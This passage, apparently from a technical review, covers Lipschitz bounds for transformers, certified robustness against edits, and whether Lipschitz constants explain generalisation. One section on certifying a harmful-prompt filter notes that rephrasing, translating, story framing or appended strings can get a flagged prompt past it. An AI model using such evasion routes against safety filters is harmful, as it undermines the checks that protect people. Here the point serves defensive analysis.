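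Like any slope at a single input, a low value of this bound does not guarantee robustness, because the slope can be much higher at a nearby input. In the earlier example, moving the middle token from 0.05 to 0 changes its attention from 99.3% on one token to an even split among three, and raises its slope from 68 to 6,667.

Low sensitivity can also make a model harder to train. Yudin and colleagues prove that the gradients of the query and key weights shrink when the rows of the attention map are all close to uniform or all sharply peaked. Training can then barely adjust where the tokens attend. The gradient of the value weights need not vanish in either case. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they found that the query and key gradients correlated with the sensitivity of the most sensitive row, after correcting for the size of the input.

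### Why embedding distance is a poor measure of a changed word

All these results measure the size of an input change by how far it moves the token vectors. For images, a small distance usually means the change is hard to see. People edit text by changing whole words, and the distance between two words' vectors may be only weakly related to how much the meaning has changed.

A language model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Jaca and colleagues found that the vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal in the first layer of the model they studied. Two orthogonal vectors of length 1 are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. If all the embeddings were exactly orthogonal and had length 1, replacing "good" with "excellent" would be as large a change as replacing it with "bad" or "seven". A certified radius of 1 would then cover no replacements, and a radius of 1.5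 would cover replacing any one word with any other. In deeper layers, where the vectors also carry information from context, distances reflect meaning better. But Jaca and colleagues stress that these spaces have no canonical distance, which is why they used several measures.

The l2 distance can also be large for small edits because it compares two sequences position by position. Replacing one token in a 100-token text changes one vector, while inserting a token at the beginning shifts all the others by one place. If the token vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the replacement produces a distance of 1.41. The insertion produces a distance of about 14 if the text is cut back to 100 tokens.

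The bounds are also uninformative when a word is replaced, because the input changes too much. With 100 tokens and all norms and $R$ equal to 1, Castin and colleagues' bound of 39 limits the output change to $39\times1.41\approx55$ for an input change of 1.41. But each output is an average of vectors of length at most 1, so it can move by at most 2, and all 100 together by at most $2\sqrt{100}=20$. The bound of 55 is correct but weaker than this limit, which follows from averaging alone.

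## Can a transformer be given a useful Lipschitz guarantee?

Researchers have trained transformers with proved Lipschitz bounds, but as of late 2026 these bounds are either far too large to certify anything or come with a heavy loss of accuracy. Researchers first have to replace or restrict ordinary attention, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant on unrestricted inputs. They then have to constrain the other layers, the weights and the residual connections, because the bounds multiply with depth.

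### Attention that is Lipschitz by design

Kim and colleagues, who proved that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz, also proposed a replacement called L2 attention. It scores two tokens by the distance between their query and key instead of by the dot product:

$$P_{ij}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_iW_Q-x_jW_K\|^2}{\sqrt k}\right).$$

For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with all weights equal to 1, the first token's output had a slope of 67 under dot-product attention. Under L2 attention, the first token's scores are 0, −100 and −100, so almost all its attention weight is on itself and the slope is 1. For tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$, the slope under L2 attention is at most about 1.65 for every $s$.

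Attention is steep only where a token divides its attention between tokens that are far apart, and L2 attention makes that difficult. Another token at distance $s$ gets only $e^{-s^2}$ times the weight that the first token gives itself. The combined weight of $N$ such tokens can match the first token's weight on itself only if $s^2$ is at most about $\log N$. The slope can therefore grow with the length of the sequence, but not with the size of the tokens.

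The argument requires the query and key weights to be the same matrix, so that every token is at distance zero from itself. Suppose the query weight is 1, the key weight is −1, and the tokens are 20, −30 and −10. The first token's query is 40 away from its own key and 10 away from each of the other two. The first token therefore splits its attention evenly between −30 and −10, and moving this token by a tiny $\delta$ moves its output by $200\delta$. Spreading the tokens further apart makes the slope arbitrarily large.

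With tied weights, Kim and colleagues prove an l2 bound that grows like $\sqrt N\log N$ and an l-infinity bound that grows like $\log N$. For a single head with 64-dimensional queries and weight matrices of norm 1, the l2 bound is about 14 for 100 tokens and 330 for 10,000. They wanted the bound for invertible networks, not for certificates. These networks need an attention branch with a Lipschitz constant below 1, so Kim and colleagues divide the branch's output by its bound. At 10,000 tokens, that would shrink the output by a factor of more than 330.

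In 2021, Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux proposed a less drastic fix, mainly for networks that process graphs. According to Brau and colleagues, it keeps the usual form of attention and rescales the scores during training.

A newer design treats attention as a step of gradient descent. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use one matrix $A$ for both the scores and the values, and subtract the attention output from the token:

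$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\eta\sum_j p_j\,Ay_j .$$

Here the $y_j$ are the tokens that $x$ attends to, and $p_j$ is the softmax of the scores $x\cdot Ay_j$. The sum is the gradient of a convex function of $x$, and its derivative is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. If none of these vectors is longer than $R$, the eigenvalues of that matrix lie between 0 and $R^2$. Setting $\eta\le2/R^2$ then keeps the eigenvalues of the whole layer's derivative between −1 and 1. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with $A=1$ and $\eta=0.02$, the derivative at the first token is about −0.33.

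The constant of 1 applies only when $x$ moves and the other tokens stay fixed. Changing a prompt changes the other tokens too, and for those Furuya and colleagues prove that the constant is finite but don't give its size. They also prove that, on bounded inputs, such transformers can approximate any scalar-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in $x$ and Lipschitz in the other tokens. They cite an anonymous 2026 paper that uses a similar idea to build a 1-Lipschitz self-attention layer.

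### LipsFormer

In 2023, Qi and colleagues published LipsFormer, a vision transformer that replaces every part of the network that can be arbitrarily steep. As Luo and colleagues describe in their review, it uses CenterNorm in place of LayerNorm. CenterNorm subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates but does not divide by their standard deviation, the step that makes LayerNorm steep. Its Lipschitz constant, before any learned gains, is $D/(D-1)$, or 1.0013 for $D = 768$ coordinates.

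In its attention layer, LipsFormer rescales queries, keys and values to length 1, so each score is a cosine multiplied by a learned number. The proved bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant grows like $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. The bound is finite for every fixed $N$, so the layer is Lipschitz at that $N$, although Luo and colleagues conclude from the growth that it is not globally Lipschitz.

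Each residual block becomes $x+\alpha g(x)$, with a learned $\alpha$ that starts between 0.1 and 0.2. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then 24 blocks with $\alpha=0.1$ have a combined bound of about 10. With ordinary residual connections, the bound would be $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

These figures hold only while $g$ keeps its Lipschitz constant of 1. LipsFormer rescales the weight matrices to norm 1 at the start of training, but Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that nothing constrains the weights after that. They add that the network may have no Lipschitz bound at all in the official code, which sets $\varepsilon$ to 0 in the step that normalises queries and keys. Like LayerNorm, that step has a finite Lipschitz constant only if $\varepsilon$ is positive.

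Qi and colleagues mainly wanted stable training without the usual tricks, such as slowly raising the learning rate at the start. Training can be stable even if the proved bound no longer holds, but a robustness certificate is valid only if the bound holds for the final weights.

### Keeping the weights bounded throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues set a limit on the weights before training and enforced it after every step. They measure a vector's size by its root mean square, so a matrix of norm $\sigma$ multiplies that size by at most $\sigma$.

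The method works best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum norm, equal to the learning rate $\eta$. Suppose a weight matrix has norm at most $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Weight decay first multiplies the matrix by $1-\lambda\eta$, and the update then adds at most $\eta$, so the new norm is at most

$$(1-\lambda\eta)\frac1\lambda+\eta=\frac1\lambda .$$

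With $\lambda=0.1$, the norm cannot exceed 10. AdamW, the more common optimiser, does not guarantee such a bound because its updates can have a much larger norm.

Newhouse and colleagues compared weight decay with several stricter methods. Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which also shrinks all the others. Their method, the spectral soft cap, mostly lowers the large ones. It replaces each singular value $s$ with $t=s-\alpha s^3$, then replaces $t$ with $t+\alpha t^3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while a value of 0.1 barely changes. Newhouse and colleagues prove that, when training with Muon, there is an $\alpha$ at every step that keeps the matrix's norm under the chosen limit. Spectral normalisation depends on power iteration, which approaches the norm from below, so its limit is exact only if it runs for enough iterations.

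They then assemble a bound for the whole network. A residual connection averages the input and the block instead of adding them:

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,x+\frac1n\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where $n$ is the number of layers. If every block has a constant of 1, the network's bound stays at 1 at any depth.

Two changes give attention a Lipschitz constant of 1, as long as its inputs have a root mean square of at most 1. The first is to divide the scores by the query dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. The dot product of a query and a key that each have a root mean square of at most 1 lies between $-d$ and $d$, so every score then lies between −1 and 1. The second is to divide the output by 3, because a change to a token affects the output through its query, its key and its value.

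If the weights may have norms above 1, the tokens can outgrow that limit. The calculation therefore makes two passes through the network. The first finds how large the tokens could become at each layer, and the second uses those sizes to bound each block's Lipschitz constant and combines the results. The blocks between attention layers are MLPs, which process each token separately with two weight matrices and an activation function. Newhouse and colleagues divide this activation by 1.1289 so that its steepest slope is 1, but their formula for the MLP's bound divides by 1.1289 again, which makes the bound slightly too small. For weights of norm 1, correcting this would raise the network's bound by at most 13%.

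### From a bound of 10 to $10^{264}$

They tested the method on NanoGPT, a benchmark in which people compete to train a small language model quickly. The models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token of internet text. "Largest activation" is the largest number that appeared inside the model on one batch of text.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
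|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted about half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text.

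The bounds are enormous because they multiply across matrices and layers. If each matrix can stretch a vector at most 16-fold, the two matrices of an MLP can together stretch it up to 256-fold. In a network of 12 layers, the residual average reduces this to $(11+256)/12\approx22$, and twelve such blocks give a factor of about $10^{16}$. Attention adds far more, because its bound also grows with the size of the token vectors, and we have to assume that every earlier layer enlarged them as much as possible.

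A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a certificate. Even a margin of 100 would give a certified radius below $10^{-262}$. Distinct 32-bit floating-point numbers differ by at least about $10^{-45}$, so the certified region contains only the original input.

Even the bound of 10 certifies very little about text. Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by its root mean square at the position where it is largest. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a root mean square change of 1 in the scores could mean that a single score changed by 224. If the top token leads by 10, the certified radius is about 0.003. Two orthogonal token vectors with a root mean square of 1 are 1.41 apart, so this radius is hundreds of times too small to cover a replaced word. A radius large enough to cover one would not be useful either, because only the largest change at any position counts, which makes replacing every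 word as large a change as replacing one. A radius that covered any single replacement would therefore cover every text of the same length, and the model would have to make the same prediction for all of them.

The constraint may still help training. In the model with the bound of $10^{264}$, the largest activation was 160, almost a thousand times smaller than the baseline's. The model's behaviour on real text is therefore far from the worst case. It trained stably without layer normalisation or the other usual safeguards, whereas the same architecture without weight limits diverged. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the small activations could allow arithmetic with fewer digits. They do not know whether training would stay stable in larger models.

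Small models kept more of their performance. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), but the baseline used a different optimiser, and Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may have been poorly tuned.

The tests of robustness to attacks covered only simple image classifiers without attention. Two of these networks had Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and each classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack, but the two were also trained with different optimisers, so the bound may not explain the whole difference.

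### Penalties without a guarantee

Some methods add a penalty to the training loss to make a transformer less sensitive, without proving a limit on its sensitivity. Specformer, from 2024, penalises the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices. JaSMin, from *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, penalises the sensitivity of softmax. For each head, it bounds the softmax Jacobian for every row of the attention map and adds the logarithm of the largest bound to the loss. This pushes the rows towards nearly uniform or sharply peaked attention, where softmax is least sensitive in l2.

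Yudin and colleagues compared the two methods on ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. On CIFAR-100, JaSMin uses the penalty described above. On Imagenette, its two versions instead compare the largest attention weights in each row with the $k$-th largest, which pushes attention to spread evenly over at least $k$ tokens. The first version uses $k=30$ and the second uses $k=70$.

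| Dataset | Training | Correct, no attack | Correct after AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 91.05% | 2.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Specformer | 90.06% | 3.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | JaSMin | 88.83% | 3.62% |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 98.00% | 6.86% |
| Imagenette | Specformer | 98.12% | 7.31% |
| Imagenette | JaSMin, first version | 97.07% | 10.62% |
| Imagenette | JaSMin, second version | 96.37% | 11.95% |

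On CIFAR-100, JaSMin raised robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, a relative gain of about 70%, but the attack still succeeded on more than 96% of the images. Ordinary accuracy fell by 2.2 points. On Imagenette the gains in robust accuracy were larger, up to 5 points, but almost nine in ten images remained vulnerable.

None of these figures is a certificate, and they depend heavily on the choice of attack. Under PGD with only four steps and the same limit of 2/255, the JaSMin network on CIFAR-100 classified 32.58% of images correctly. Using that attack alone would have overestimated the network's robustness at least ninefold.

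Yudin and colleagues also measured the slope of each network at the CIFAR-100 test images, leaving out the first layer. JaSMin lowered it considerably, while Specformer hardly changed the average. These measurements do not bound the slope at nearby points. The versions of JaSMin used on Imagenette do not work directly with the masked attention of language models, because the first few tokens have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to.

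### Certificates counted in edits

For text, the number of changed characters is a more natural measure than the distance between token vectors. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. "Cat" and "cart" are 1 apart, even though the insertion also moves the final "t".

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, the first method that computes a Lipschitz bound with respect to Levenshtein distance. If one edit can change the top class's lead over a rival by at most $G$, dividing the lead by $G$ and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot overturn the prediction.

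Finding $G$ requires a distance that also works inside the network, where characters have become vectors. This distance is the smallest total over all alignments of two sequences, where each dropped vector adds its norm and each matched pair adds the distance between its two vectors. An inserted character adds one vector, and the shift of everything after it doesn't increase the distance. A convolution with a window of ten characters spreads the new vector over ten positions, and the sum of the norms of the convolution's ten weight matrices limits the total effect. The network then adds up all positions, so the final change can be no larger than the alignment distance. Dividing each layer by its own constant gives a network with $G$ of at most 1.

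The networks had a single convolutional layer and read text character by character. For each dataset, the table shows the version that certified the most texts against one edit. The attack figures come from a search for harmful edits.

| Dataset | Correct | After attack, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | After attack, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
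| SST-2 (film reviews, sentences) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

The results for Fake-News are the best by far, but they rest on only 50 texts. With one edit, it is also possible to try every change. On AG-News this exhaustive check verified 62.1% of texts, so the Lipschitz certificate missed more than a third of the robust texts. However, an AG-News text can have over 85,000 possible one-edit changes, and the check took 29 seconds per text, compared with a hundredth of a second for LipsLev. With two edits, the exhaustive check was too slow to finish.

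Enforcing the constant greatly reduced accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, networks with ordinary training classified 86% to 89% of sentences correctly, while the constrained networks classified 63% to 67% correctly. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets 55.7%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried penalising $G$ instead of fixing it. Weak penalties produced accurate networks with no certified predictions, and strong penalties produced networks that gave nearly the same answer to every input.

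The method does not cover transformers, and attention's lack of a Lipschitz constant is only one reason. Most language models also use a tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens before they reach the network. One extra letter can change how a whole word is divided, and tokenization has no known Lipschitz constant. A transformer could take single characters as input instead, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that transformers do poorly on character-level tasks.

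Randomised smoothing avoids these obstacles because it needs no Lipschitz constant for the network. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses it to certify text classifiers against a given number of edits. The worst case in its proof is when every edit is a replacement.

### Certified transformers in late 2026

In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues say they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider the Lipschitz redesigns better suited to stable training than to certification. Furuya and colleagues cite several papers that use Lipschitz control to try to certify transformers, mostly for images. Some of the resulting networks keep little of the original design. LipShiFT, for example, replaces attention with shifts.

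Hu and colleagues made the same choice for LipNeXt. They borrowed other ideas from transformer-era networks but left out attention, which "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

A certified network described as using "attention" may not use self-attention. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) claims a global Lipschitz bound of 2 for a network with "randomized attention". This attention is a random mask that multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1, chosen independently of the input, so it cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. Self-attention, by contrast, is hard to bound because its weights depend on the input.

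### What a certificate would cover in a language model

If someone built an accurate language model with a useful certificate measured in edits, it would be most valuable in a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. If the filter flags a prompt and the certificate covers five edits, nobody can get that prompt past the filter by changing up to five letters.

But an attacker can rephrase a flagged prompt, translate it or present it as part of a story, and any of these can change most of its characters. Adding a 100-character string to the end of a prompt takes 100 edits, while the certificates in the table cover one or two. And if the filter wrongly passes a harmful prompt, the certificate guarantees that slightly altered versions pass too.

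A larger radius would not solve this, because harmless and harmful requests can be very close. "How do I make a bomb?" becomes "How do I make a comb?" with one edit. A filter certified to flag everything within one edit of the first question must also flag the second.

Certifying a written answer is harder than certifying a label. A language model generates one token at a time, so a certificate for a 200-token answer has to cover 200 choices, and the least certain choice limits the certified radius. That choice may be between two words with the same meaning, in which case a change would do no harm. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, guaranteeing that the most likely token stays the same does not guarantee the same answer.

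## Does a small Lipschitz constant explain why a network generalises?

A network generalises if its error on new data is close to its error on the training data, and the difference between the two is called the generalisation gap. Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant can reduce this gap, but there is little evidence that the constant explains why ordinary networks, which have no such limit, do well on new data. A small gap alone also doesn't make a network useful, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

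Papers on this subject make claims of very different strength. One is that a formula gives a valid upper limit on the test error, though its value may be far above 100%. Another is that networks with lower values of the formula tend to have lower test error, which can be true even if the formula measures nothing that causes the difference. The strongest is that a small Lipschitz constant makes a network generalise. Luo and colleagues come close to this claim when they list generalisation among the properties that Lipschitz continuity governs, but the theorems mostly support only the claim about an upper limit.

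### Why limited sensitivity might help

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network decides by the sign of one score and gives a training picture a score of 0.5. It gives the same label to every picture within a distance of 0.5. If the correct label also stays the same within that distance, one correctly classified example guarantees correct answers throughout that neighbourhood. With enough examples, these neighbourhoods cover all possible inputs, and the network makes no mistakes on new ones. A network without a Lipschitz constraint could fit the same examples but change its label right next to each of them.

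The problem is that the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover the input space grows rapidly with its dimension. If each example covers all points within a distance of 0.1, five examples are enough for a line from 0 to 1. A square with sides of length 1 needs at least 32, and a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs at least 3.9 billion.

Prach and Lampert prove a guarantee of this kind for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. If inputs consist of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and some classifier is always right under l-infinity changes of up to $\delta$, then $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ training examples are enough for the rule to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% under changes of up to $\delta/2$. For CIFAR-10 images, with $d=3{,}072$ and $\delta=8/255$, that is about $10^{4625}$ examples, while the real training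 set has 50,000.

### A capacity bound that ignores the architecture

Béthune and colleagues turn the neighbourhood argument into a bound on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. If a class can fit any labels on a million inputs, then fitting a million training examples is no evidence that the classifier has learned a pattern. Classical theory guarantees a small generalisation gap once the number of examples is well above the VC dimension.

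They consider 1-Lipschitz functions with a single score that give an answer only if the score is at least $m$ in absolute value. For inputs from a bounded region $\mathcal X$ in $n$ dimensions, they state that

$$\left(\frac1m\right)^{n}\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal X)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}\;\le\;\text{VC dimension}\;\le\;\left(\frac3m\right)^{n}\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal X)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)},$$

where $B$ is a ball of radius 1. The reason is simple. Two inputs with opposite answers have scores at least $2m$ apart, so the inputs themselves must be at least $2m$ apart. Conversely, if all the inputs in a set are that far from each other, some 1-Lipschitz function produces any labelling of them. The VC dimension is therefore the number of points that fit into the region at a spacing of $2m$. (The lower limit should have $2m$ in place of $m$. In a square, for small $m$, the published version is slightly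 higher than the number of points that fit.)

The formula's main attraction is that it does not depend on the number of layers or weights, but its exponent is the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images and a margin of 36/255, the usual certified radius, the corrected lower limit is above $10^{5152}$ and the upper limit is about $10^{7543}$. A larger margin does not help much. Any two different images whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 are at least 1 apart, so even with $m=0.5$ the class can label all $2^{3072}\approx10^{925}$ of them in every possible way.

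A 1-Lipschitz network can still overfit. Béthune and colleagues conclude that one can make such a network as big as one likes "without risking overfitting", as long as the margin is appropriate, but their bound shows only that enlarging the network cannot raise the VC dimension past a fixed limit. That limit is so high that it does not rule out overfitting on any real dataset. Their own 1-Lipschitz network overfitted almost completely when it learned random labels for CIFAR-100 images, since nothing can predict such labels on new images better than chance. Large margins don't prevent overfitting either. Prach and Lampert trained networks that had wide margins on nearly all training images but did much worse on test images.

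Another of their theorems has a similar limitation. It shows that, for a fixed bound on the Lipschitz constant, the lowest achievable training loss approaches the lowest achievable test loss as the training set grows, which is not true of unconstrained networks in general. But the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, so we can't use it to judge whether 50,000 images are anywhere near enough.

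### The spectrally normalised margin bound

A more refined bound uses the weights that training actually found. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, every network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

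Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples on which the correct class fails to lead by more than $\gamma$. $\|X\|_2$ is the l2 length of all the training inputs taken together, or about $\sqrt n$ times the length of a typical one. $W$ is the largest width of any layer, counting the input, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The most important quantity is $R$, the spectral complexity:

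$$R=\Big(\prod_i\rho_i\|A_i\|\Big)\Big(\sum_i\Big(\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The first factor is the product of the layers' spectral norms $\|A_i\|$ and the activations' Lipschitz constants $\rho_i$. Bartlett and colleagues call it the network's Lipschitz constant, but it is only an upper bound on that constant. The second factor measures how far each weight matrix is from a reference matrix $M_i$ chosen before seeing the data, such as zero, or the identity for a residual network. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the l2 lengths of the rows of $A_i-M_i$. The theorem covers networks that alternate weight matrices with fixed activation functions, so it does not apply directly to self-attention, where the tokens determine the attention weights.

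The bound divides $R$ by $\gamma$ for the same reason that the certified radius divides the margin by the constant. Multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies both $R$ and the margins by ten, so the bound stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that this normalisation is essential. Without $R$, scaling up the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small without changing the predictions or the test error.

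The value of the bound is usually far above 1, even for well-behaved networks. Take ten layers with orthogonal 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrices, ReLU activations and zero reference matrices. Every spectral norm is 1, so the first factor is 1 and the network is 1-Lipschitz. Every matrix has 1,000 rows of length 1, so the second factor is $(10\times1000^{2/3})^{3/2}$, or about 32,000. With 50,000 inputs of length 10 and $\gamma=1$, the main term is

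$$\frac{10\times\sqrt{50{,}000}\times31{,}600}{50{,}000}\times\ln1000\approx9{,}800,$$

before any hidden constants. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway. The term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so bringing it down to 1 would take almost five trillion examples. In an ordinary network the product of norms, which was 36 million for AlexNet, makes matters much worse.

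Bartlett and colleagues show that, for the class of ReLU networks whose layer norms have a product of at most $r$, the capacity to fit random noise grows at least in proportion to $r$. The product is therefore not just an artefact of the proof, and a better bound would have to use more information about the network than its layer norms.

"Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" tests whether its bound rises and falls with the gap between training and test error, and doesn't propose the bound as a literal limit on the error. Its experiments trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with real labels and with random ones. The product of norms was higher for random labels, where the gap was larger. The product kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. Margins normalised by the bound also indicated that MNIST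 was much easier than CIFAR-10, and that CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins.

### Do such measures predict the gap?

These comparisons kept the network the same and changed the data, but a practitioner usually has one dataset and many possible networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures across many networks trained on the same dataset. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and three settings for each of seven choices, such as depth, width and learning rate, which gives $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. Training stopped when the loss reached about 0.01, so nearly all the networks fitted the training data,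 but their generalisation gaps varied widely.

Kendall's rank correlation compares every pair of networks. It is 1 if the network with the higher measure always has the larger gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and about 0 if the measure doesn't help predict which gap is larger. A measure could score well just by detecting depth, so Jiang and colleagues also calculated an average over comparisons in which only one of the seven choices differs.

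| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Changing one choice at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap with random errors added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

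The spectral bound was the worst measure in this table. Networks with higher bounds tended to have *smaller* generalisation gaps, and this held for each of the seven choices separately. The correlation was −0.908 when only depth changed. Every extra layer adds a factor to the product, but the deeper networks in this experiment generalised better. Raising dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, usually narrowed the gap and may have made the norms grow. The negative correlation means the bound is still informative about the gap, mostly because it reflects depth.

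This does not contradict the theorem. A network with an upper limit of 10 million can still have a lower test error than one with an upper limit of 10,000. The experiment also does not show how the true Lipschitz constants compare, because it measured products of norms, which can grow rapidly with depth while the true constant hardly changes.

Sharpness, which did best, measures how small a change to the weights is enough to spoil the network's fit to the training data. It therefore concerns sensitivity to the weights, not to the input. But *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues by their worst-case performance instead of their average. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction.

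Some measures are also sensitive to training choices that barely affect the network's performance. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and calculated the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. With a small training set and one common optimiser, the path norm was about $10^5$. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate, 0.01, reduced it to about 0.1. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 brought it back to between $10^5$ and $10^6$, and the test error hardly changed throughout.

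For networks whose outputs do not depend on the scale of their weights, two training procedures can provably produce the same function at every step while the weights in one grow by orders of magnitude. The two networks therefore have the same true Lipschitz constant and the same test error, but a measure based on weight size gives them very different values.

Some bounds on the error are below 1. Zhang and Louis recommend one based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data, not on a Lipschitz constant. In their tests, it stayed close to the actual error and ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty, but it cannot show how the choice of optimiser affects the result.

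### Bounds that cover every network at once

Part of the difficulty may be the method of proof. Most such bounds, including the spectral one, rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the gap for every network in a class and therefore for whichever one training produces. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases where this method cannot work. In these cases, even the smallest reasonable class, which contains only the classifiers that gradient descent actually produces, gives an error bound above $1-\varepsilon$, although all of those classifiers have test errors below a small $\varepsilon$.

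An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every input has a mirror image that is equally likely and has the same label, and training produces a classifier that is right everywhere except at the mirror images of its training examples. New inputs almost never coincide with those few points, so the test error is practically zero. For any training set, the class also contains the classifier that training on the mirrored set would have produced. That classifier gets every example in the original set wrong, but its error on new data is practically zero. A limit on the difference between training and test error that holds for the whole class must therefore be close to 100%, although the difference is almost zero for the classifier that training actually returns.

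The result applies to two-sided bounds on the difference, for particular linear classifiers and networks. It does not prove that every uniform-convergence bound fails for every network, but it does mean that a tighter Lipschitz bound may not be enough to make these theorems informative.

### How the constant changes with width and noisy labels

Other researchers measure the slopes of trained networks instead of bounding them. Khromov and Singh found that the steepest slope at the training data grew 63-fold during training in a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, and 40-fold in one with 65,536. These networks were trained with cross-entropy, and a squared-error loss produced similar behaviour. A freshly initialised network therefore has a much smaller constant than a trained one, even though its predictions are no better than chance.

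Comparing fully trained networks gives a different result. As a network gets wider, its test loss often rises until the network is just large enough to fit all the training data, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and found that the steepest slope at the data, the average slope and the product of layer norms all rose and fell with the test loss. They report similar trends for other datasets, for vision transformers and for squared-error loss.

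Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, independently found the same pattern in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers after randomising up to 20% of the training labels. Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root mean square of the slopes at the training points, so it may be well below the steepest slope even among those points.

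More label noise does not always increase a network's Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh shuffled anywhere from none to all of the labels in CIFAR-10. More noise made the network steeper as long as it could still fit the labels, because neighbouring images then often needed different outputs. Beyond that point, more noise made it flatter. In the extreme case, a network that cannot fit purely random labels does best by giving the same output for every input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 even though it has learned nothing.

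Very wide networks fitted random labels with gentler slopes than narrower networks did. But no network can predict random labels on new images better than chance, so the gentler slopes did not improve generalisation. A small Lipschitz constant can help only if the labels follow a pattern that a smooth function can capture.

### The universal law of robustness

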